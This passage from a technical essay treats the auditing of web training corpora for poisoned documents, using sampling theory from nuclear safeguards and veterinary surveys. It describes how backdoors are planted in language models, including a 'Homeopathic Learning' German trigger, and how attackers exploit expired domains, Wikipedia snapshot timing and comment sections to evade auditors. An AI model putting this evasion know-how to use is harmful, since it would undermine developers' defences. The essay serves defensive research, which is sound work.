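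Inspectors also know the smallest K they have to worry about. Each container holds a limited amount of uranium, so collecting 1,500 kilograms takes at least 75 containers. No physical limit sets a minimum number of poisoned documents, and the number needed could fall if attackers improve.

An inspector also has a declaration to compare each item with. If the operator declares 20 kilograms and the scale shows 5, the item is false. But small discrepancies are hard to measure, and a diverter can take a little from many containers instead of emptying a few. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agency deals with this. It calculates the chance of selecting a false item and the chance of identifying it once selected, combines them for every plausible number of false items, and plans for the number that gives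 the lowest detection probability. A corpus auditor would similarly need to know how the number of poisons an attacker needs changes with how conspicuous they are, and experiments so far have measured this only in scattered cases.

### Dividing the corpus into groups

Kreutzer and colleagues uncovered bad data by sampling each language separately, but dividing the corpus into groups (strata) does not by itself make a sample more likely to contain a poison. If the auditor reads the same share f of every group, a poison has the same chance of being missed whichever group it is in, and the chance of missing all K is still (1 − f)^K.

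It loses nothing either, and safeguards inspectors rely on this. The IAEA's manual gives an example of a plant with seven groups of containers and three ways of spreading a diversion across them. The chance of missing the diversion within a single group was often well over 50%, but the overall chance of missing it was 4.4%, 4.9% and 4.3% in the three cases, below the planned 5%.

To do better, the auditor has to correctly identify which groups of documents are more likely to contain poison and read more of those. Suppose a tenth of the example corpus comes from sites that strangers can edit, and the auditor has time to read 310,000 documents. The table shows the detection probability under three plans.

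| Where the 250 poisons are | Whole corpus sampled evenly | Half the sample from the suspect tenth, half from the rest | Whole sample from the suspect tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the suspect tenth | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| Half in the suspect tenth | 26% | 56% | 78% |
| None in the suspect tenth | 26% | 15% | 0% |

Reading only documents from the suspect tenth is more likely to find a poison than reading an even sample whenever more than a tenth of the poisons are there. Any reasonable suspicion should easily meet that condition, so auditors have a strong reason to use what they know about sources. The drawback, shown in the bottom row, is that a clean result then gives no information about the other 234 million documents.

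Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*, worked out the best use of such suspicions when exactly one item is bad and the searcher can assign each item a probability of being the bad one. If the searcher can put the items in order, it is best to inspect the most suspicious first. With no information, finding the bad item among N items takes (N + 1)/2 inspections on average. If the bad item has a 90% chance of being in a particular tenth of the population, searching that tenth first reduces the average from about 0.5N to 0.1N.

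Sometimes the searcher cannot control the order of inspection and can only make some items more likely to come up, as with travellers at a checkpoint. If the same item can come up again, the best probability of inspecting it is proportional to the square root of its suspicion. An item 81 times as suspicious as another should therefore come up 9 times as often. Heavier targeting wastes inspections on items already checked and leaves the rest rarely inspected. Both results assume that the suspicion assigned to each item is correct, and Hoogstrate and Klaassen acknowledge that in practice it often will not be.

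### Reading whole sites

Drawing individual documents at random is usually better for detecting poisons than drawing whole sites and reading each one in full, even though attackers may find it convenient to put many poisons on one site. A random sample of documents has the same chance of containing a poison however the poisons are arranged. When the auditor draws whole sites, the chance depends on the number of poisoned sites, which may be much smaller than K.

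Suppose every site in the example corpus has 50 documents, roughly the average number of pages per host in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive. The corpus then has 5.2 million sites, and 250 poisons could fill five of them. An auditor who reads 62,000 randomly chosen whole sites, or 3.1 million documents, has a 5.8% chance of including at least one of the five. Drawing the same number of documents individually gives a 95% chance of including at least one poison.

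The audit of fine-tuning in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) shows how much grouping can matter. The auditor samples blocks of training steps, and the paper calculates that 1,401 poisoned examples from an earlier attack would span at least 22 blocks. If the attack touched only 22, the auditor would need to check 12.7% of all blocks for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, by the formula above. If the 1,401 examples were scattered individually, a 0.21% sample would be enough. Plant inspectors face the same problem with pests that live in colonies, and NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a North American manual, gives a separate method for them.

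Sampling by site could still save effort if an auditor could judge a whole site from one page. This might work for five sites filled with poison, but the auditor would have to look at 45% of all sites, or 2.3 million, for a 95% chance of reaching one of the five. If the 250 poisoned pages were on 250 different sites, 62,000 sites would be enough for the same chance. But each poisoned site would also have 49 harmless pages, so checking one page would nearly always miss the poison.

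### An attacker who knows the plan

An attacker who knows that the auditor reads mostly forums, for example, can put the poisoned documents somewhere else. Game theorists study such conflicts as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources and a possible violator each choose a strategy based on what they expect the other to do.

If the documents are indistinguishable before reading and the attacker scatters the poisons uniformly at random, then however the auditor chooses n documents, the chance of missing every poison is the P(miss) derived above. Likewise, if the auditor draws n documents uniformly at random, the chance of a miss is P(miss) wherever the attacker puts the poisons. When both sides choose at random, then, neither can do better by changing its own plan. So no reading plan can need fewer than 3.1 million documents against a well-scattered attack, unless the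 auditor has some information about where poisons are likely to be.

The auditor usually has some information about where poison is likely to be, because an outsider cannot write to every site. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, notes that when some groups offer a violator more profit than others, inspections should concentrate on those groups, as violations do. The best inspection plan still leaves the violator some uncertainty. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) works through a case with six locations, ten hidden items and four inspections. The inspector always checks two of the locations, never checks one, and checks the other three with probabilities of 24%, 80% and 96%. The hider places some items in all six, including the two that are always checked, because an inspection can miss them.

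Predictable rules do badly against an informed attacker, even when they do well in tests. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), which compares methods for finding mislabelled images planted in training data, reports that the methods' ranking reverses once the attacker knows which one is in use. Random sampling at least avoids this weakness, because an attacker who knows the method still can't predict which documents will be drawn.

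Inspection can also prevent violations, and for this a moderate detection probability may be enough. In Avenhaus's model, a violator gains d if undetected and loses b if caught, while obeying the rules brings neither gain nor loss. Violation doesn't pay if

β < b/(b + d),

where β is again the chance of a miss. If the gain and the penalty are equal, any detection probability above 50% deters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) adds that an inspector who can commit to a randomised plan in advance can keep the other side honest for as long as inspections remain.

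This helps nuclear inspectors, who deal with a known state that has much to lose, far more than it helps the auditor of a web corpus. A sample of 30,000 documents from the example corpus misses all the poisons 97.2% of the time, so it would deter only an attacker who stood to lose about 34 times as much as they stood to gain, and someone who posts pages anonymously may lose only those pages if caught.

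### What a clean sample should do to a prior belief

The rule of three gives the highest poisoning rate at which a random sample would still contain no poisoned documents at least 5% of the time. It does not give the probability that the corpus is poisoned, so how much an auditor should worry after a clean sample also depends on how likely poisoning seemed beforehand.

Winkler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. An old version caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new version had one. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the new risk, twelve times the old rate. But if doctors start out expecting the new version to be about as safe as the old, the same data give a bound of 0.11%. With few or no events in the data, the result depends heavily on the starting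 assumption, and they argue for stating that assumption openly instead of relying on a supposedly neutral one.

For poisoning, let π be the auditor's initial probability that the corpus contains 250 poisons, and suppose the only alternative is that it contains none. Bayes' rule gives the probability after a clean sample as

π × P(miss) / (π × P(miss) + 1 − π).

| Clean documents read | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
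|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.97% | 9.7% | 49.3% |
| 120,000 | 0.89% | 9.0% | 47.1% |
| 3.1 million | 0.05% | 0.55% | 4.7% |

Finding no poisons in a sample of 30,000 documents should barely change an auditor's belief about a small attack, but it can rule out larger ones. Suppose the auditor starts with a 5% probability of 250 poisons, a 5% probability of 260,000 (a rate of 0.1%) and a 90% probability of none. The large attack would have put about 30 poisons in the sample, so finding none all but rules it out. The probability of the small attack stays at about 5%, so the total probability of poisoning falls from 10% to 5.1%.

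### Finding one poison and removing enough

Detection probability is the chance of finding at least one poison. It is the right measure for an inspector who only has to prove a violation, but a developer also needs to stop the model from learning the behaviour. A random sample of 3.1 million documents from the example corpus has a 95% chance of containing a poison, but on average it contains only three of the 250. Deleting those three would leave 247, which is almost certainly enough for the backdoor to work.

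Random review removes poisons only in proportion to the share of the corpus that reviewers read. If they read a share f and delete every poison they see, the expected number left from K poisons is K(1 − f). In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisons were too few to plant a gibberish backdoor. To cut 250 poisons to an expected 100, reviewers would have to read 60% of the corpus, or 156 million documents, which would take one person 1,300 years. More than 100 poisons would still remain nearly half the time. To be 95% sure of leaving 100 or fewer, reviewers would have to read about 65% of the corpus.

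Removing only some of the poisons can leave much of the harm in place. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* compares two methods that removed the same number of images. One caught roughly half as many poisons as the other, and the backdoor in its resulting model was more than twice as successful.

A single confirmed poison is still a useful lead. Once reviewers have one, it makes sense to read the rest of the site it came from, and they can also search the corpus for similar documents. *SAGE* (2026) tests this kind of search on image datasets that contain 250 or 500 poisons. For three attacks, two verified poisons were enough to recover most of the others, as long as the method also had a set of clean examples balanced across the types of image. With that balanced set, it wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images. With an unbalanced set, it needed about five verified poisons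 and wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

A similarity search may work less well on web text, which is far more varied than these datasets. Random sampling is also a slow way to collect the first examples. An auditor would have to read about 4.9 million documents from the example corpus to have a 95% chance of drawing at least two poisons, and about 9.4 million to have the same chance of drawing at least five.

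## Recognising a poison once it has been drawn

The detection probabilities so far assume perfect reviewers, but real reviewers miss some poisons and flag some harmless documents. The recognition rate, s, is the chance that a reviewer or program flags a poison it examines, and the false-flag rate, φ, is the chance that it flags a harmless document. Halving s doubles the sample needed. False flags can be a much bigger problem, because a few correct flags are easily lost among thousands of mistaken ones.

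### Missed poisons

An audit catches a given poison only if the sample contains it, which has probability n/N, and the reviewer then recognises it, which has probability s. The poison therefore escapes with probability 1 − sn/N, and the chance that all K escape is about

P(miss) ≈ (1 − sn/N)^K ≈ e^(−nsK/N).

The only change from the formula for perfect reviewers is that s multiplies the sample size. Reviewers who recognise one poison in ten must read ten times as many documents to have the same chance of detecting one. Vets use a formula of the same form for the chance of detecting a disease by testing n animals. AusVet's *Important formulae for surveillance* gives it as 1 − (1 − sensitivity × prevalence)^n, where sensitivity is the share of infected animals that test positive.

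For the example corpus, with its 250 poisons among 260 million documents, the formula gives these figures.

| Recognition rate | Documents to read for 95% detection | Working years for one reader | Detection probability after reading the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1 million | 26 | 100% |
| 50% | 6.2 million | 52 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 31 million | 258 | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 155 million | 1,290 | 99.4% |
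| 1% | more than the corpus holds | – | 92% |
| 0.1% | more than the corpus holds | – | 22% |
| 0% | no number is enough | – | 0% |

An auditor can also conclude less from a clean result when reviewers recognise only a fraction s of the poisons they read, because the upper bound from the rule of three rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). If reviewers recognise one poison in ten and find none in 30,000 documents, the auditor can say only that the corpus probably holds no more than 260,000 poisons.

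While unread documents remain, a second reader has a better chance of finding a first poison by reading new documents than by rereading those the first reader checked. If each reader recognises a poison with probability s, and they miss poisons independently, together they recognise 1 − (1 − s)² of the poisons in the documents they both read, which is 19% when s is 10%. Having the second reader read the same number of new documents instead would double the expected number of catches.

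The formula also assumes that a reviewer's chance of recognising one poison is independent of whether they recognise the others, which may be badly wrong. One attacker's poisons are likely to resemble each other, so a reviewer who fails to recognise the first may fail to recognise any. Suppose reviewers always recognise half of the possible attacks and never recognise the other half. Their average recognition rate is 50%, so by the table's figures, reading 6.2 million documents would give a 95% chance of detection. The true chance is just under 50%, and reading more documents cannot raise it above 50%.

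### How vets handle false positives

Veterinary scientists have long had to deal with both errors, because international trade rules require exporters to show that their animals are free of certain diseases, and the tests are imperfect. The manual for epiR, a software package for epidemiologists, includes a worked example of a survey for brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in dairy herds. The test on each herd's milk detects 90% of infected herds. The vets want a 95% chance of detecting the disease if it is present in 5% of herds.

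If healthy herds never test positive, the vets need to test 66 herds, and a single positive shows that the disease is present. If 2% of healthy herds test positive, they need to test 221 herds out of 5,000 and accept up to eight positives, a limit called the cut-point, as consistent with a healthy population. A sample of that size would produce about four positives on average if no herds were infected, and about 14 if 5% were.

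The method comes from Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*. They noted that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population, or both. Their formula considers every number of infected animals, j, that the sample might contain. In the notation used here, the chance of exactly k flags is

P(k flags) = Σⱼ P(j poisons in the sample) × P(k flags, given j poisons),

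where each of the j poisons produces a flag with probability s and each of the n − j harmless documents produces one with probability φ. The surveyor then looks for the smallest sample, and the cut-point to go with it, that keeps both the chance of missing the disease and the chance of a false alarm acceptably low. Green, in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, explains why the two have to go together. Raising the cut-point prevents false alarms but makes it easier to miss the disease, so the sample must grow to compensate.

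When a test can give false positives, the required sample grows much faster as prevalence falls. In the brucellosis example, a survey designed to detect infection in 10% of herds needs only 82 herds, so halving the prevalence to 5% multiplies the sample by 2.7. Without false positives, the sample would roughly double. When false positives are possible and the disease is very rare, each halving of prevalence multiplies the sample by four.

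### False flags in a web corpus

To make the same comparison for a corpus, an auditor starts with the share of documents that reviewers flag. This share averages φ in a clean corpus and φ + (s − φ)K/N in a poisoned one, or roughly φ + sK/N if reviewers are much more likely to flag a poisoned document than a harmless one. An auditor who can't tell which flags are correct has to decide whether the observed share is high enough to indicate poisoning.

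By chance alone, the share of flags in a sample varies around its average with a standard deviation of about √(φ(1 − φ)/n). To pass 95% of clean corpora, the auditor sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above φ. To catch 95% of poisoned corpora, the average for a poisoned corpus must be another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. The gap of sK/N must therefore equal 3.29 standard deviations, and solving for n gives

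n ≈ 10.8 × φ(1 − φ)/(sK/N)².

This approximation holds when poisons are much rarer than false flags. The poison rate K/N is squared, so halving it quadruples the required sample. The next table assumes reviewers recognise every poison but also flag 1% of harmless documents. The last column gives the sample needed if the auditor could check each flag and discard the mistaken ones.

| Poison rate | Documents to read if flags cannot be checked | Documents to read if every flag can be checked |
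|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 110,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 11 million | 30,000 |
| Example corpus, 1 in 1.04 million | about 120 billion | 3.1 million |

The auditor could not check 120 billion documents even by reading the whole example corpus. Reading all of a clean version would produce about 2.6 million false flags, give or take 1,600, so adding 250 correct flags would barely change the total. If the auditor set the threshold so that a clean corpus had a 5% chance of raising an alarm, the poisoned corpus would have about a 7% chance of raising one. Green's program stops with an error message when even testing the whole population is not enough.

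Better reviewers would help, but reading the whole example corpus without checking flags would work only if their false-flag rate were below about 1 in 45,000.

The auditor would also have to know the false-flag rate almost exactly, since the threshold depends on it. According to *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on a tapeworm infection, overestimating a test's false positives sets the threshold too high, so officials may declare an infected region free of the disease. In the example corpus, an auditor who believed the rate was 1.001% when it was 1% would expect 2,600 more false flags than occurred, an error ten times the number of poisons.

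### Checking every flag

If an auditor can investigate each flagged document and establish whether it is a poison, false flags only add work. One confirmed poison proves that the corpus contains poison, however many false flags came before it. Vets avoid large cut-points in an outbreak the same way. According to *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from APHIS, the US agriculture department's animal health service, laboratories can repeat a test, send samples elsewhere for confirmation or get more samples from the farm. Surveyors can then treat the whole procedure as having almost no false positives.

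In the example corpus, reviewers who wrongly flag 1% of clean documents would raise about 31,000 false flags and, on average, three correct ones while reading 3.1 million documents. If each flag took an hour to check, one person would need about 15 working years to check them all, on top of 26 years of reading. That is possible in principle, unlike reading 120 billion documents.

APHIS also warns that a procedure strict enough to remove nearly all false positives will miss more infected animals. For an auditor, the recognition rate s has to be the chance that reviewers flag a poisoned document and the later check confirms it. If reviewers flag every poisoned document but the later check wrongly clears one in five, s is 80% and the necessary sample grows to 3.9 million documents. Only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct, so after clearing thousands of harmless pages, a checker may become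 too quick to clear the next one.

Even a well-designed survey establishes less than the phrase "freedom from disease" suggests. In 2019, vets looked for African swine fever on Atauro, an island in Timor-Leste with about 5,000 pigs. Phillips, Mee and colleagues (2021) report in *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* that all 33 pigs tested were negative. This gave 96.8% confidence that fewer than 10% of the island's pigs were infected, and 10% would be about 500 pigs. If 5% had been infected, a random sample of 33 would still have contained no infected pigs nearly one time in five.

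A limit of 10% makes more sense for a virus than for poisons. Swine fever spreads quickly, so an outbreak is unlikely to stay at a few animals for long. The number of poisons in a finished corpus is fixed, and 250 can be enough to do harm. Auditors should therefore base the rate they aim to detect on evidence about how few poisons can do harm. Michael, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions*, make a similar argument about parasitic worms. They used models of transmission to estimate how rare an infection must become before it dies out, and found levels well below the 1% target health programmes had been using.

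Their method also allows the conclusion "insufficient evidence", when the survey results are consistent with both an infected population and a disease-free one. The same conclusion would be right for most sample audits for a small poisoning attack, because a clean result is nearly as likely with 250 poisoned documents as with none.

### How well people and models recognise poisoned text

These calculations need values for s and φ, but published measurements of how well people recognise poisoned training documents are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from Oepen and colleagues, who compared two readers of Czech web text and found that they disagreed widely about what seemed unnatural. Poisoning is probably harder to judge. A reviewer might notice a page of gibberish but reasonably dismiss it as ordinary junk, because the web is full of broken text.

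An audit team could measure how well its reviewers recognise poisons by mixing known test poisons into the documents they read. *Unlocking plant health survey data* describes a related method for tree inspectors, which estimates each inspector's sensitivity and false-positive rate separately. In its simulated surveys, 25 inspectors each examine 80 to 120 trees in areas with more disease and the same number in areas with less.

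For text, a moderate-sized test would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer recognised 10 of 100 test poisons, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 5% to 18%. The sample needed from the example corpus would then be between 18 million and 63 million documents. The result would also apply only to poisons like the test ones, and the auditor doesn't know what a real attacker would write.

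A very low false-flag rate is even harder to demonstrate. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to read about three million documents known to be harmless, and flag none of them, to show a rate below one in a million, which is about as much reading as the audit itself.

Language models can read far more text than people can, and researchers have begun to use them as judges of training data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a model judge's precision, the share of its top-rated suspicions that were really poisons, fell as they diluted the poison in samples of 100 conversations. This would be expected even if the judge's error rates stayed the same, because

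precision = sK/N ÷ (sK/N + φ)

when poisons are rare, and only the first term in the denominator shrinks as poisons get rarer. In the same study, a different model judged whether trained models' conversations showed the planted behaviour. It knew what to look for, and it agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations. All five disagreements were false flags. That is good performance for many purposes, but it is nowhere near what an auditor would need for poisons at one in a million, unless a person or another program could check the flags.

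Draganov and colleagues found that some of their poisoned data passed even a judge that had a full description of the attack. The difficulty may come from reading one document at a time more than from the judge itself. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write that model judges can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that the task becomes much harder when a subtle signal is spread across a dataset. They identified the planted trait in Draganov and colleagues' data with a method that analyses the dataset as a whole.

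### Whether a document is poisoned on its own

An auditor can check a flag only by establishing some fact about the document. But a document is a poison because of who put it in the training data and why, and its text may show neither. If a poison reads exactly like a harmless page, reviewers who go by the text alone are equally likely to flag either. Then s = φ, and the expected share of documents flagged is φ however many poisons there are, so a larger sample can't help.

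Some experiments come close to this. In research on subliminal learning, Anthropic and its collaborators had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened only when both models came from the same base model. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which other researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second Terminator film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the date of the first film, the model adopted the bad Terminator's goals. The training data contained no malevolent examples for a reviewer to find.

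Investigators could train a small model on the suspicious documents and see what it learns, but this test could miss a poison. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which poisoned examples that had little or no effect on their own created a backdoor once the researchers added similar clean examples.

In the main experiment, researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the lists, which contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these examples, and it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none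 of the others.

The researchers found the same pattern when they tested three other behaviours. In the first test, outdated bird names led the model to write like someone from the 19th century. The second used answers that exploited the wording of a grading rule, each paired with an instruction to do so, and the researchers measured harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The third used an image classifier and handwritten digits with a small white patch.

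| Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The results for the language models and the classifier vary in strength. The rise in harmful answers is modest, and an untrained model already gave them 4.3% of the time. The model that judged the 19th-century style was lenient, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge. The German result is harder to dismiss, because training on the 5,000 poisoned examples for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned examples without clean ones produced at most 4%.

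Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model work out what the behaviour goes with. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model could associate German with either. They assume that it more readily picks the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean data contains the same task without the name or any influence from the German instruction, which leaves the name as the better predictor. They express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

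L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and a perfect match (q = 1), 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 clean examples. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the close agreement with 72% is not evidence for it. It also doesn't explain why one of their models learned the German backdoor without clean data when there were enough poisoned examples.

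An auditor who tests only the flagged documents can therefore wrongly clear them. The test should also include ordinary data, and the choice of that data matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German backdoor disappeared.

The experiments also make it harder to define a poison by its effect. Suppose a document counts as poisoned if removing it and others like it would prevent the unwanted behaviour. The 5,000 German-influenced lists then qualify, since the model learned no German from the clean lists alone. But removing the clean lists would also have prevented the behaviour, and nobody would want to call those poisoned. Whether a set of examples is harmful can therefore depend on the rest of the corpus, even though only some of the examples come from an attacker.

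It is unknown how far this applies to web corpora. Apart from the image classifier, the experiments fine-tuned two small open models on data the researchers had constructed, and none involved pretraining. There is also some reason to expect the effect to weaken at very low poison rates. In the German experiment, adding more clean data lowered the success rate again once each batch of examples processed together contained, on average, less than one poisoned example. To average one poisoned document per batch, training on the example corpus would need batches of about a million documents, or a billion tokens, which is far more than developers normally use.

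## What records of origin can establish

A planted document can read exactly like a harmless one, so an auditor also needs evidence from outside the text. Provenance is verifiable information about where a document came from, who could change it, and whether it has changed since collection. With good provenance, an auditor could set most of the corpus aside as safe and read documents only from the rest.

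An auditor can skip further checks on a document only if it matches what was originally recorded (integrity), the auditor knows who could have written it (authorship), and those people are trustworthy. Developers can check integrity easily and almost perfectly. Authorship is much harder to establish for web pages, and trust remains a judgement that an attacker can exploit.

### What a hash proves

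The usual tool for checking integrity is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same code, and any change gives a completely different one. SHA-256, the function that Carlini and colleagues recommend, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code starting with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one starting with 185f8db3. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

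When a dataset's maintainer first collects a document x, the maintainer computes its hash, h = H(x), and publishes h next to the document's address. A developer who later downloads a document x′ from that address keeps it only if

H(x′) = h.

Every document can be checked this way because the hashes need little storage. Each hash is 32 bytes, so a full set for the example corpus would need about 8 gigabytes, less than 1% of the space the text needs. The check also catches practically every change, which no human reviewer could do.

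A matching hash shows only that a document has not changed since the maintainer recorded the hash. If the page was already poisoned at that point, later copies of the poisoned page will pass the check, and the page will fail it if the site's owner deletes the poison.

To make a digital signature, the signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the industry group C2PA, explains that one of the group's signed records, called a Content Credential, can protect a training set stored in a single file. For a web corpus, the signer is normally the organisation that released the dataset, which will not have written the pages or read most of them. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National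 Security Agency and its partners, acknowledges that Content Credentials alone can't show whether something is true.

### Content that changes after someone lists it

Integrity matters because the maintainers of many datasets publish only a list of web addresses, with a caption or label for each, to save storage and avoid problems with privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the maintainer saw the pages, and by then someone else may control them. Carlini and colleagues called attacks that exploit this delay split-view poisoning, in the founding study of how an outsider could get material into a web-scale dataset.

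"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" deals mainly with expired domain names. When a site's owner stops paying for its name, anyone can register it and decide what appears at the old addresses. The researchers examined ten image datasets and found that someone could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned images, 0.01% is about 41,000 images.

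Older lists were generally more exposed. Expired domains accounted for 6.5% of the images in a dataset from 2010, but only 0.3% in LAION-2B-en, from 2022. Downloading a list early wouldn't have removed the risk. When Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. Compiling the list had taken nearly a year, long enough for some domains to expire.

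To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, always returning an error so that nobody received altered images. They counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. Separately, on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images for each picture they targeted, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model gave the targeted picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In another version, a filter for obscene images wrongly flagged the targeted picture in 90% of cases. The researchers also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

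Checking files against their original hashes stops split-view poisoning, but it also discards many harmless files. Carlini and colleagues compared the original files of CC3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would therefore discard 62% of the available images. Probably almost all of these would be harmless, because sites often resize or re-encode images. A looser "perceptual" hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can craft an image that passes it.

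This drawback helps explain why adoption has been patchy. Before the study, only two of the ten datasets came with cryptographic hashes, and most of the popular download scripts for those two ignored them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they had logged. But the check is optional, as are LAION-400M's hashes, because many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one. Three large datasets that appeared after the study's first release had no such hashes.

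### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia has a different weakness, which is that dataset builders work from snapshots it publishes twice a month. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if a malicious edit is live when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even after they undo it. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning and estimated that an attacker could use it to alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions they examined were more exposed than the English one.

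These figures come from records of past edits, since the researchers made none of their own. The figures don't account for Wikipedia's limits and bans on people who edit too much, so Carlini and colleagues consider such high rates unlikely in practice.

A hash is no help here, because the snapshot with the malicious edit is the original. The proposed defences instead make the attacker keep the edit in place for longer. If the snapshot program copied articles in random order over a period T, and editors took an average time Δ to undo vandalism, the protected share of articles would be about

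1 − Δ/T.

If Δ is 2.5 hours and T is 24 hours, this is about 90%. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors. Editors undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave about a fifth as many malicious edits in the snapshot. Both defences depend on editors noticing the edit, so they are weaker for articles and languages that few people watch, and they fail against text that looks fine to a human reader.

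Wikipedia has editors and a public record of every edit, but Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version of a page to compare with and no curator to catch malicious changes. A page can also change completely between visits for innocent reasons, so a large change is weak evidence of tampering.

### How much reading a trusted source saves

Suppose an auditor can nevertheless vouch for 95% of the example corpus, perhaps because it comes from publishers that control everything on their sites. That leaves 13 million documents. If all 250 poisoned documents are among them, the auditor still has to read 1.19% of the remainder for a 95% chance of drawing at least one, but that is only about 155,000 documents. Reading them would take one person 1.3 working years, compared with 26 years for the 3.1 million documents that the whole corpus requires.

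In general, vouching for a share v of the corpus multiplies the required sample by 1 − v, as long as the vouched-for part contains no poisons. The next table drops that assumption, but the sample still comes only from the other 13 million documents.

| Poisons among the 13 million | Detection probability after 155,000 reviews | Reviews needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 155,000 |
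| 125 | 78% | 308,000 |
| 25 | 26% | 1.47 million |
| 5 | 5.8% | 5.9 million |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

If the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that all 250 poisoned documents are in trusted sources and an 80% chance that they are all among the 13 million documents outside, reviewing 155,000 of the outside documents gives a 76% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing more of them can't raise that chance above 80%.

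The vouching also has to be extremely accurate. The trusted part contains 247 million documents, so 250 poisoned ones would be about one in a million. A judgement about a publisher's reputation may be right for nearly all of its pages and still be wrong that often. Confirming by random sampling that the trusted part is clean would give up nearly all of the saving, because the auditor would have to sample 2.9 million documents for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250.

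### Strangers' text on reputable pages

Public comments are the clearest reason to doubt that a reputable address makes all the text on a page trustworthy. A newspaper or well-known blog may write all its own articles but let anyone post comments below them. The page then has a reputable address and an unaltered hash, but part of its text comes from strangers.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in this way would reach a training corpus by multiplying three probabilities: that a crawled page has comments, that the planted text survives when a program extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters. The table breaks the filters into their three steps and applies the results to a million crawled pages.

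| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

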